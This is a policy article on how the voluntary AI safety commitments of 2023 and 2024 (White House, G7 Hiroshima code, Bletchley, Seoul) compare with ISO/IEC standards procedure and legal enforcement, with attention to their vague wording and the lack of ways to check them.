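# Voluntary AI safety commitments and their path to international technical standards

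## How a promise can become a standard, and a standard a legal duty

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies or governments make, without legal obligation, to limit the risks of the most capable AI systems. The best-known ones were made in 2023 and 2024: promises that the White House obtained from American companies, a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, a declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in England, and further promises that companies made around a summit in Seoul. They mainly concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, and developers, the companies that train such models.

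*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found a common complaint among researchers that many international efforts to govern AI rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles despite the technology's high risks. A technical standard can make such a commitment precise enough for an outsider to check, and the standard can later become law. This happened with steam boilers in the United States. In 1915, after decades of explosions, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building boilers safely, and state governments then wrote it into law.

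### Commitment, standard and law

A commitment, a standard and a law can all contain the same instruction, for example to test a product for dangerous faults before selling it. They differ in the four ways below.

| | Voluntary commitment | International standard | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The company or government that makes the promise, often after talks with others | Experts and national delegations in a standards body, by consensus | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one |
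| How precise it is | Usually a sentence or paragraph of intent | Defined terms and numbered provisions, sometimes with a test method | Often a general duty, with the detail left to regulators or standards |
| Who checks | Mostly the party that made the promise; journalists and researchers from outside | The user itself, its customer, or an independent certifier | Regulators and courts |
| What follows a breach | Criticism and loss of trust | Loss of a certificate or a customer, but no penalty from the standards body | Fines, orders, damages, in some cases prison |

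A voluntary commitment can have some legal effect before any standards body takes it up. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception, and it has brought such cases over privacy policies. But the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove that a company broke it.

### Kinds of standard

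O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, three researchers who made the case for AI safety standards before the commitments of 2023, take their definition from a US government circular: rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, meant for common and repeated use. That covers documents of very different strength. Four kinds matter for AI safety:

- A terminology standard fixes the meaning of words. ISO 9000 defines "nonconformity" and other terms of quality management, so that a supplier and a buyer in different countries mean the same thing.
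- A management process standard prescribes how an organisation runs itself. ISO 9001 requires a manufacturer to set quality objectives, keep records and correct its mistakes, whatever it makes.
- A test method standard prescribes how to measure something. In the Charpy test, a pendulum breaks a notched metal bar and the laboratory records how much energy the bar absorbed.
- A performance limit states what result is good enough. The European standard for bicycle helmets caps the deceleration of a dummy head in a drop test at 250 times the force of gravity.

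The helmet limit of 250 depends on the test method. Unless the standard fixes the drop speed, anvil and dummy head, two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same helmet. A management standard avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring the product, but for the same reason a firm can meet ISO 9001 and still consistently make poor goods.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides existing AI standards along similar lines. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems, ISO/IEC 42005 gives a method for assessing the impact of an AI system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what auditors of AI management systems must know. Other standards deal with data formats and design practice. Many of the safety commitments would need a limit on how much risk a general-purpose model may pose, but the list has no category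 for such limits.

### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards on AI through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their members are national organisations, and each country has one delegation and one vote in joint committees. Companies have no vote, but a national body can appoint their employees as experts, who then act in a personal capacity.

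ISO announced in May 2026 that a single rulebook would replace the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and their joint committee from 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). That rulebook, the 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), sets out the following stages. "P-members" are countries that have signed up to work actively in a committee and must vote; other countries may observe.

| Stage | Text under discussion | Who decides, and in what time | Condition for moving on |
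|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or early draft | The committee, within 24 months | A formal proposal; otherwise automatic cancellation |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members, in 12 weeks or at least 8 | Two-thirds of votes in favour, plus experts from at least four P-members (five in larger committees) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus in the group |
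| Committee | Committee draft | P-members, after 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus of the P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies, in 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies, in six weeks | The same two tests |
| Publication | International standard | The central office, within six weeks | None |

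The formal definition of consensus here is general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The chair must hear objectors and try in good faith to reconcile them, but may record an objection and proceed. Objectors can appeal. If the chair doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the question.

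In the later ballots, the limit on negative votes is often harder to meet than the two-thirds requirement. Suppose that 30 P-members vote on an enquiry draft, 22 for and 8 against. The draft has the required two-thirds support, with 73 per cent in favour, but fails because 27 per cent of the votes are negative. If four countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the share against falls to 24 per cent and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count, so a country that objects on purely political grounds must also give a technical reason for its vote to count. A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes skips the approval stage.

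With a single round of comments and the default 12 weeks for a proposal, the minimum periods for ballots and consultations total 38 weeks, not counting drafting. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. ITU puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months.

Committees that cannot agree in time, or whose subject is still changing, can publish something weaker than a full standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements and needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent market needs, may also contain requirements, but it needs only a simple majority and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it. A Technical Report contains only information, so nobody can comply with it, although its cover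 carries the same ISO and IEC names as a full standard.

A standard can also start as a document written outside the committee. Under the adoption procedure in the new rulebook, the organisation that wrote it may apply to a committee for the status of "Recognized Submitter". If two-thirds of the P-members voting agree, the organisation can propose the document, and after a further four-week ballot the text may go straight to the enquiry stage. An industry association with a finished safety code could in principle use this procedure to avoid the years of drafting, provided that enough countries accept a text they did not write.

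### Conformity assessment and accreditation

Conformity assessment uses testing, inspection, auditing or certification to show whether a firm follows a standard. The firm may assess itself and issue a declaration, or a customer may send its own inspectors. An independent body may also assess the firm and issue a certificate, but ISO does not issue certificates itself.

Certifiers usually earn their fees from the firms they examine, so someone has to check the certifiers too, a process called accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial and applies its methods consistently, usually against international standards (ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories). Accreditation bodies in different countries agree to recognise one another's work, so a buyer in Japan can rely on a test report from Germany.

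Certification can only be as good as the underlying standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an auditor found a working management system for AI, but it is little evidence of how any particular model will behave. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the British government's AI Security Institute that tests of AI models could not yet serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. An accredited laboratory would face the same limit, because accreditation confirms only that a laboratory applies existing methods properly.

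### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct route is for a legislature or regulator to cite an existing standard in law, so that everyone the law covers must follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the usual American sequence: safety experts in an industry converge on good practice, a private standards body turns some of it into a standard, and government incorporates the standard into regulation by reference. International bodies may later harmonise it across countries. US federal policy is to prefer private standards to government-written ones, although agencies may still write their own. The European Union often works in the reverse order, passing a law in general terms before harmonised standards fill in the detail.

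Using standards appeals to lawmakers because they need less technical judgement of their own, and because a standards body can revise its text faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Developers also have a reason to take part, since American law gives genuine standard-setting some protection from antitrust claims, making it less risky for competitors than private talks about safety. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Industry employees fill many of the seats, private bodies answer to no electorate, the procedures are slow, and a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read. ITU also reports that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to participate, which gives large technology companies disproportionate influence.

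A reply to the post by O'Keefe and colleagues raises a difficulty more specific to frontier AI. Standards mostly raise the minimum by spreading the leading firms' good practices to everyone else, and they seldom change what the leaders do. But the frontier commitments are addressed above all to the leaders, so a standard based on them would have to change the leaders' own practices. The reply describes this as a serious obstacle, though not an insurmountable one.

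Governments can also require certification as customers. When a ministry makes a certificate a condition of its tenders, only suppliers that want the contract have to comply. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a certificate under Cyber Essentials, a basic computer security scheme. A government can introduce such a requirement quickly because it needs no new statute, but the requirement has little influence on companies that can do without government business.

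A standard also becomes binding between firms when a buyer writes it into a contract, because the buyer can then sue for breach if the supplier fails to meet it. Insurers may refuse to cover a client that does not follow a recognised standard, or may charge it more. In the 1890s, American fire insurers also helped to finance Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire risk. But insurers need some way to estimate losses, and they have little experience of rare and very large accidents.

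Courts can also give a standard legal weight, even where no law or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what a careful firm would have done. A firm that ignored the standard may have to explain why. Compliance helps the defence but does not always suffice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radio receivers, although few tug companies supplied them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care. Regulators may reason similarly. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the FTC had repeatedly implied that following "independent standards" on AI might be necessary under the laws it enforces, or might at least help to show compliance.

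International trade law adds a reason to prefer international standards over national ones. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to technical regulations, which are compulsory rules for products. Article 2.4 requires a government that wants such a rule to base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. A regulation that pursues a legitimate aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted. Article 5.4 sets a parallel duty for conformity assessment by central governments.

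Peru won a case against the European Communities under the rule in 2002. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard let sellers use the name for others if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the Europeans had not used the standard as a basis for their regulation.

Worldwide use alone does not make a document an international standard for this purpose. In November 2000, the WTO's committee on the subject adopted six principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC say their procedures safeguard these principles. A code that a few developers agree among themselves would have difficulty meeting them, however good its content. Later trade agreements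 have copied the principles; Law Insider's *Common use of International Standards Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from 26 documents that requires the parties to apply them.

The WTO rule applies only once a country has decided to regulate, and only governments can bring a complaint. The agreement covers products, while a separate treaty covers services. Because people mostly use frontier models as a service over the internet, it is debatable how far Article 2.4 applies to them.

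A government, buyer or court can only enforce a text that specifies exactly what the company must do, how to measure compliance, who checks it, and what happens if the company fails. Standards committees can help with the first two, and certifiers with the third. The consequences of failure have to come from a law, a contract or a court, because ISO and IEC have no power to punish anyone.

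## The commitments of 2023 from the White House, the G7 and Bletchley Park

The White House commitments, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration all appeared between July and November 2023. The later texts borrowed from the first, and none specified a test method, a limit on acceptable risk or a penalty.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. American officials consulted 20 other governments while developing the text. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024 (White House,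 *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

The table below lists the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and what an outsider could check about each. Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

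| Promise | What the companies said they would do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias | Whether the company reports such tests, but not how thorough they were |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing information on risks with other companies and governments, and join or set up a forum for it | Membership of a forum, but not what members tell one another |
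| 3. Security of weights | Restrict access to staff who need it and watch for insider threats | Almost nothing without access to the company |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or extend existing schemes to AI | Whether a scheme exists and covers AI systems |
| 5. Marking AI-made sound and images | Add watermarks or records of origin, and build tools to recognise the company's own output | Whether the marks are present, if outsiders can use the tools |
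| 6. Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and societal risks for significant new releases | Whether a report exists and covers these topics |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | Published research, but the companies promised no particular amount |
| 8. AI for major problems | Support work on climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and public education | Announced projects, again with no promised amount |

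*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies' public conduct against this text. It noted that only the sixth promise obliges companies to make information public, and that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the rest. (The first promise also relies on the sixth, since companies are to describe their red-teaming procedures in the same reports.) A company could therefore neglect the security of its weights without anyone outside noticing. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full description of the defences would help a thief. An auditor bound to confidentiality could have inspected them, but the text gives no one that role.

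The promises were also limited in scope. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier at the time. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out within days that this left out every system at or below the level of GPT-4. Senator Mark Warner, who had asked companies for similar promises in April, objected in letters to signatories that people could misuse or steal less capable models too.

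Nobody defined "overall more powerful", so it is unclear how to treat a model that beats GPT-4 at programming but does worse at other tasks. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date of each release. The first reading covers nearly every leading model of the following years, while the second exempts a developer whenever a competitor already has a stronger model on the market.

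Officials changed the comparison for the second group of companies. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This made sense for companies well behind the frontier, which would otherwise have promised very little about their own products. But the new version also had more qualifications. Companies had to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and existing contracts. Wang and colleagues criticised the use of essentially the same promises for companies with very different businesses, since securing model weights has little relevance to a company that largely doesn't develop models.

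Technical standards appear in two of the eight promises. Under the second, companies would use their forum to develop and adopt shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the American standards agency NIST, or future standards for red-teaming. Under the fifth, they would work with standards bodies "as appropriate" on ways to tell AI-made sound and images from human ones. ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, highlighted this cooperation in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which gave them a place to share information but is not a standards body.

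The White House presented the promises as a first step and said that managing the risk would require new laws. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made one part of the promises compulsory. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order was soon repealed, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' promises.

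### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At their May summit, G7 leaders established the Hiroshima AI Process to promote safeguards for advanced AI internationally, and on 30 October they announced that they had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, according to the National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles and code conduct artificial intelligence*.

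The principles and the code each have eleven points covering the same subjects. The principles set out general aims for organisations, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on them with more detailed guidance for developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* recounts that in December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a larger framework that includes both principles and a code. The framework's principles are for "all AI actors", according to *Documents of Achievement* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, while the code remains specific to developers of advanced systems.

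In shortened form, the eleven actions in the code are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and use.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
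6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage data quality.

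The code goes further than the White House text on risk management. Developers should test systems at several points in their life, using internal and independent external testers, and document the results. The list of dangers closely follows the American one but adds nuclear weapons, models that train other models, disinformation, and chain reactions that could harm a whole city or field of activity. Under the fifth action, developers should also maintain an up-to-date risk management policy and train their staff to follow it.

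The code does not specify how much risk is too much. Testing should help to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", and the introduction rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. Either phrase could have been developed into a risk criterion, the standard an organisation uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the G7 gave no level of severity or likelihood for either. Two developers could therefore assess the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either clearly departing from the code.

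The public reports should cover every significant new release and include details of safety evaluations, red-teaming results, and limitations that affect how people can use the system. The fourth action covers information that a developer may not want to publish, such as evaluation reports and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should share it with other organisations and public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. There is no deadline for reporting an incident and no definition of how serious an incident must be to be reported.

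The tenth action makes the code the most explicit of the three texts about technical standards. The G7 encouraged developers to work with standards bodies when they design their testing methods, cybersecurity policies, public reports and ways of marking content, which covers most of what a later standard would need. A developer that didn't work with standards bodies would break no clear obligation, because the action only encourages participation.

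Unlike the White House commitments, the code had no signing ceremony or list of signatories. According to its introduction, organisations including companies, universities, public bodies and civil-society groups "may endorse" it. Companies instead published statements of support, such as Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which also welcomed the extension of the White House promises beyond the United States. But a statement of support does not specify which of the eleven actions the company will carry out, or by when. The code's wording is odd because in several places organisations "commit" to do something, although none had signed the text.

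In October 2023, the G7 code only encouraged developers to assess themselves, and each country could implement the actions in its own way. The G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and other bodies. The OECD later produced a voluntary reporting form.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. Ritchie and colleagues report that some members of Sunak's party opposed inviting China, while his advisers thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. Ritchie and colleagues consider it the first joint commitment on the risks of AI signed by all the leading AI nations.

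*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. The attending governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for making it safe, including by testing it.

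The governments set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies suited to their own circumstances, including ways to measure and test models. They also supported an international network of research on frontier safety and agreed to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. The declaration set no deadlines for the national policies and only encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

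### Britain's list of safety processes

Five days before the summit, the UK government published a more specific paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes nine processes that a developer might include in its safety policy. Six correspond to promises that companies had made in July: testing, reporting, security, handling reports of flaws, marking AI-made content, and research on risks. Officials suggested two of the others, monitoring misuse and controlling what goes into the training data.

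The remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", has no counterpart in the July promises and comes closest to something an outsider could check. A developer assesses a model's risks before training it and again before release. It sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It also sets warning levels below the most serious thresholds, and informs the government when a model crosses one. After adding the safeguards, the developer assesses the remaining risk, perhaps by asking whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test from British workplace safety law.

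The paper also sets a useful condition for a good threshold: observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached it. Officials conceded that the methods of the time could not achieve this. They doubted that anyone could define tests that would reliably detect every risk, so developers might also have to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings. Observers weighing such evidence can easily disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

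None of this was compulsory, and officials called the paper a "potential menu" from which each developer could choose the processes that suited it. But the government had asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. Anthropic had already published its first safety framework, which tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks over the following months. The request produced public documents within weeks, which a standards committee could not have done. However, the government did not require the policies to cover anything in particular, so readers could not tell whether the measures a company chose to describe were enough.

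### Government testing before release

Ritchie and colleagues recount that shortly before the summit, Sunak said that only the developers were testing frontier models, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The resulting agreement on testing depended on the companies' cooperation.

A smaller group discussed this on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not in this group. The participants agreed that developers and governments should work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Governments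 recognised that they had a growing role in making sure external evaluations take place, and planned to share the results with countries where developers would release the model.

The governments planned to work towards common testing methods and to develop shared standards "in due course". Their external evaluations would take account of established international standards where possible, although there were few to use in 2023. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time, and its first aim was to be ready to test the models due in 2024.

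But the statement did not oblige any company to hand over a model, set a minimum testing period, or give any government the power to delay a release after a bad result. It was also only a summary by the British chair, and the companies did not sign it. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the summit by calling for binding requirements on developers of powerful AI.

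### How the three texts compare

The table covers the companies' July 2023 text, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration. Britain's processes paper and the statement on testing were separate from the declaration.

| | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Named companies that accepted the text | Any organisation developing advanced AI | Governments, with encouragement to developers |
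| Risks covered | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias | Much the same, plus nuclear weapons, disinformation, threats to democracy and chain reactions | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and disinformation |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases in scope | Internal and independent external testing at several stages | Developers bear responsibility; governments to develop metrics and tools |
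| Disclosure | Public reports on significant new models in scope | Public reports on significant releases, and disclosure of risk policies | Encouragement to be open about plans |
| Mention of standards | Shared standards through a forum; work with standards bodies on marking content | A separate action on developing and using international standards | None |
| Means of checking | None beyond the companies' own reports | Self-assessment; monitoring tools promised for later | None; another meeting in 2024 |

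All three texts leave important decisions to the party that is supposed to act. In the September version of the White House commitments, the company judges which dangers are "relevant to the model's capabilities". But one purpose of testing is to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so a developer that assumed this danger was irrelevant could skip the test that might have proved it wrong.

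The Bletchley governments called for "context-appropriate transparency", which could mean publishing full test results, briefing a ministry in private or releasing a short summary. Keeping some results secret is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. A precise rule could have named an authority to receive such results in confidence.

To judge the companies, Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises in the White House text into 30 yes-or-no questions. They found one passage especially hard to interpret, in which companies "commit generally" to protecting children, advancing privacy and supporting their safety teams. Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on every question, and their first answers differed in about a quarter of the 480 cases. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording,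 although uneven documentation by the companies also contributed.

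## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

None of the 2023 texts specified how much risk was too much. At the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

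### Signatories and deadline

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Nine of them had already accepted the White House commitments. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed.

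The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the UK government added the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). This brought the total to twenty, of which twelve had published a framework by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

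### The eight commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) opens with a preamble that restates all eight White House promises in one sentence and calls them current best practices. Three "outcomes" and eight numbered commitments follow. Companies such as Naver and Zhipu had not signed in Washington, so the promises in the preamble were new to them too.

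| Outcome | Commitment | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated; monitor how close models are to them; explain the choice and give specific examples |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds |
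| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model |
| | V | Keep improving its methods; contribute to and take into account best practice, international standards and science |
| Accountability | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for all this, and keep reviewing its internal governance |
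| Transparency | VII | Publish how it is carrying out the first six commitments, with two exceptions; share further detail with trusted actors, including its home government |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows the framework |

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide someone with a biology degree through making a dangerous virus. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant questions, then judges how much risk remains. It may release the model only if it considers the remaining risk low enough. Otherwise it must hold the model back and, if no safeguard would suffice, stop developing it.

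In 2023, no test result obliged a company to hold a model back, and Britain suggested thresholds and pauses only as options. The main advance at Seoul was that every signatory promised both, which let outsiders compare each company's later conduct with its commitments. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul text drew on the existing frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three therefore had little to add to their practice, while most other signatories had to write a framework from scratch.

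### Who sets the threshold

Each company sets its own thresholds. Under the second commitment, it should do so "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but the company chooses whom to trust and need not follow their advice. The text also doesn't list the severe risks that a framework must cover.

The resulting limits are hard to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the thresholds that signatories had published for cyberattacks. A model crosses one of Magic's thresholds if it lets an expert attacker find previously unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure at least ten times more cheaply. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, without a number. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but had not specified a threshold. A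 company could leave out a whole category of risk in this way and still claim to have kept the second commitment.

Companies may also choose what the threshold measures: a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards, or the setting in which people use the model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines two of the main types: risk thresholds, which specify how likely and how severe a harm may be, and capability thresholds, which specify a model ability and the safeguards that would be adequate for it.

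Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they are hard to reconcile with the promise to keep risk "below the thresholds". A filter can make a dangerous ability harder to misuse, but the model usually still has the ability and so remains above a threshold based on capability alone. The company has to decide whether its safeguards are adequate, and the commitments give no measure of adequacy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper published a month after the summit, said it was unclear whether the capability thresholds then in use kept risk at an acceptable level.

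The text says that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should be able to do so or how. Standards would need to define what makes a threshold testable.

A company may also change its threshold. The preamble allows the signatories' approaches to evolve with the science, provided they publish the changes and the reasons for them. This flexibility is sensible, because a threshold set in 2024 could easily turn out to be wrong. But a company could also use it to raise a threshold that its next model is about to reach, and the text doesn't require the company to announce the change before releasing the model.

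### What the wording permits

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. It matters most in the first, where it makes risk assessment before and during training optional. A company that first assesses a model after training can still decide not to deploy it, but has already developed it. The promise not to develop an intolerably dangerous model therefore depends on early assessments that the company may judge unnecessary. A finished model may also pose risks before its release, because staff may use it inside the company for months and thieves may copy it.

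Outside testing is also optional. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", but they do not have to give evaluators access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from the previous month that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

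The fourth commitment is stricter and makes no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead with equally dangerous models, although competition is an obvious reason to break it. However, the company itself assesses whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, so a developer under commercial pressure can judge that it is without openly abandoning the commitment.

The seventh commitment lets a company withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, for example by showing attackers how to get round a safeguard, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company therefore cannot withhold information only because it is a trade secret, and must weigh secrecy against the public's interest in knowing. But the company makes this judgment itself, and readers cannot assess it without seeing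 what was withheld.

Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For most leading developers, that country is the United States. Britain co-wrote the commitments and had the most active testing institute at the time, but none of the twenty signatories has its headquarters there, so it would need separate agreements to obtain the information. The eighth commitment requires even less, since a company can satisfy it by reporting that no outsiders are involved.

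Two passages connect the companies' promises to rules that others might write later. One is the fifth commitment, under which companies "will contribute to and take into account" international standards and emerging best practice. This is firmer than the encouragement in the G7 code, but a company can take a standard into account and still reject it. Once a standard on frontier risk exists, though, critics can reasonably ask every signatory how it responded, and a company that ignored the standard altogether would be in breach.

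The other passage is in the second commitment, where thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which a company's home government is party. If governments agreed on common limits, companies would be expected to adjust their own thresholds to match. The ministers who met in Seoul the next day took up the task of agreeing on such limits.

### What governments agreed

Governments produced three texts at Seoul, and the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them all. The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals, and supported work to put the Hiroshima code into practice. The leaders also recognised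 the particular responsibility of frontier developers. They used the word "note" for the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic language stops short of endorsement.

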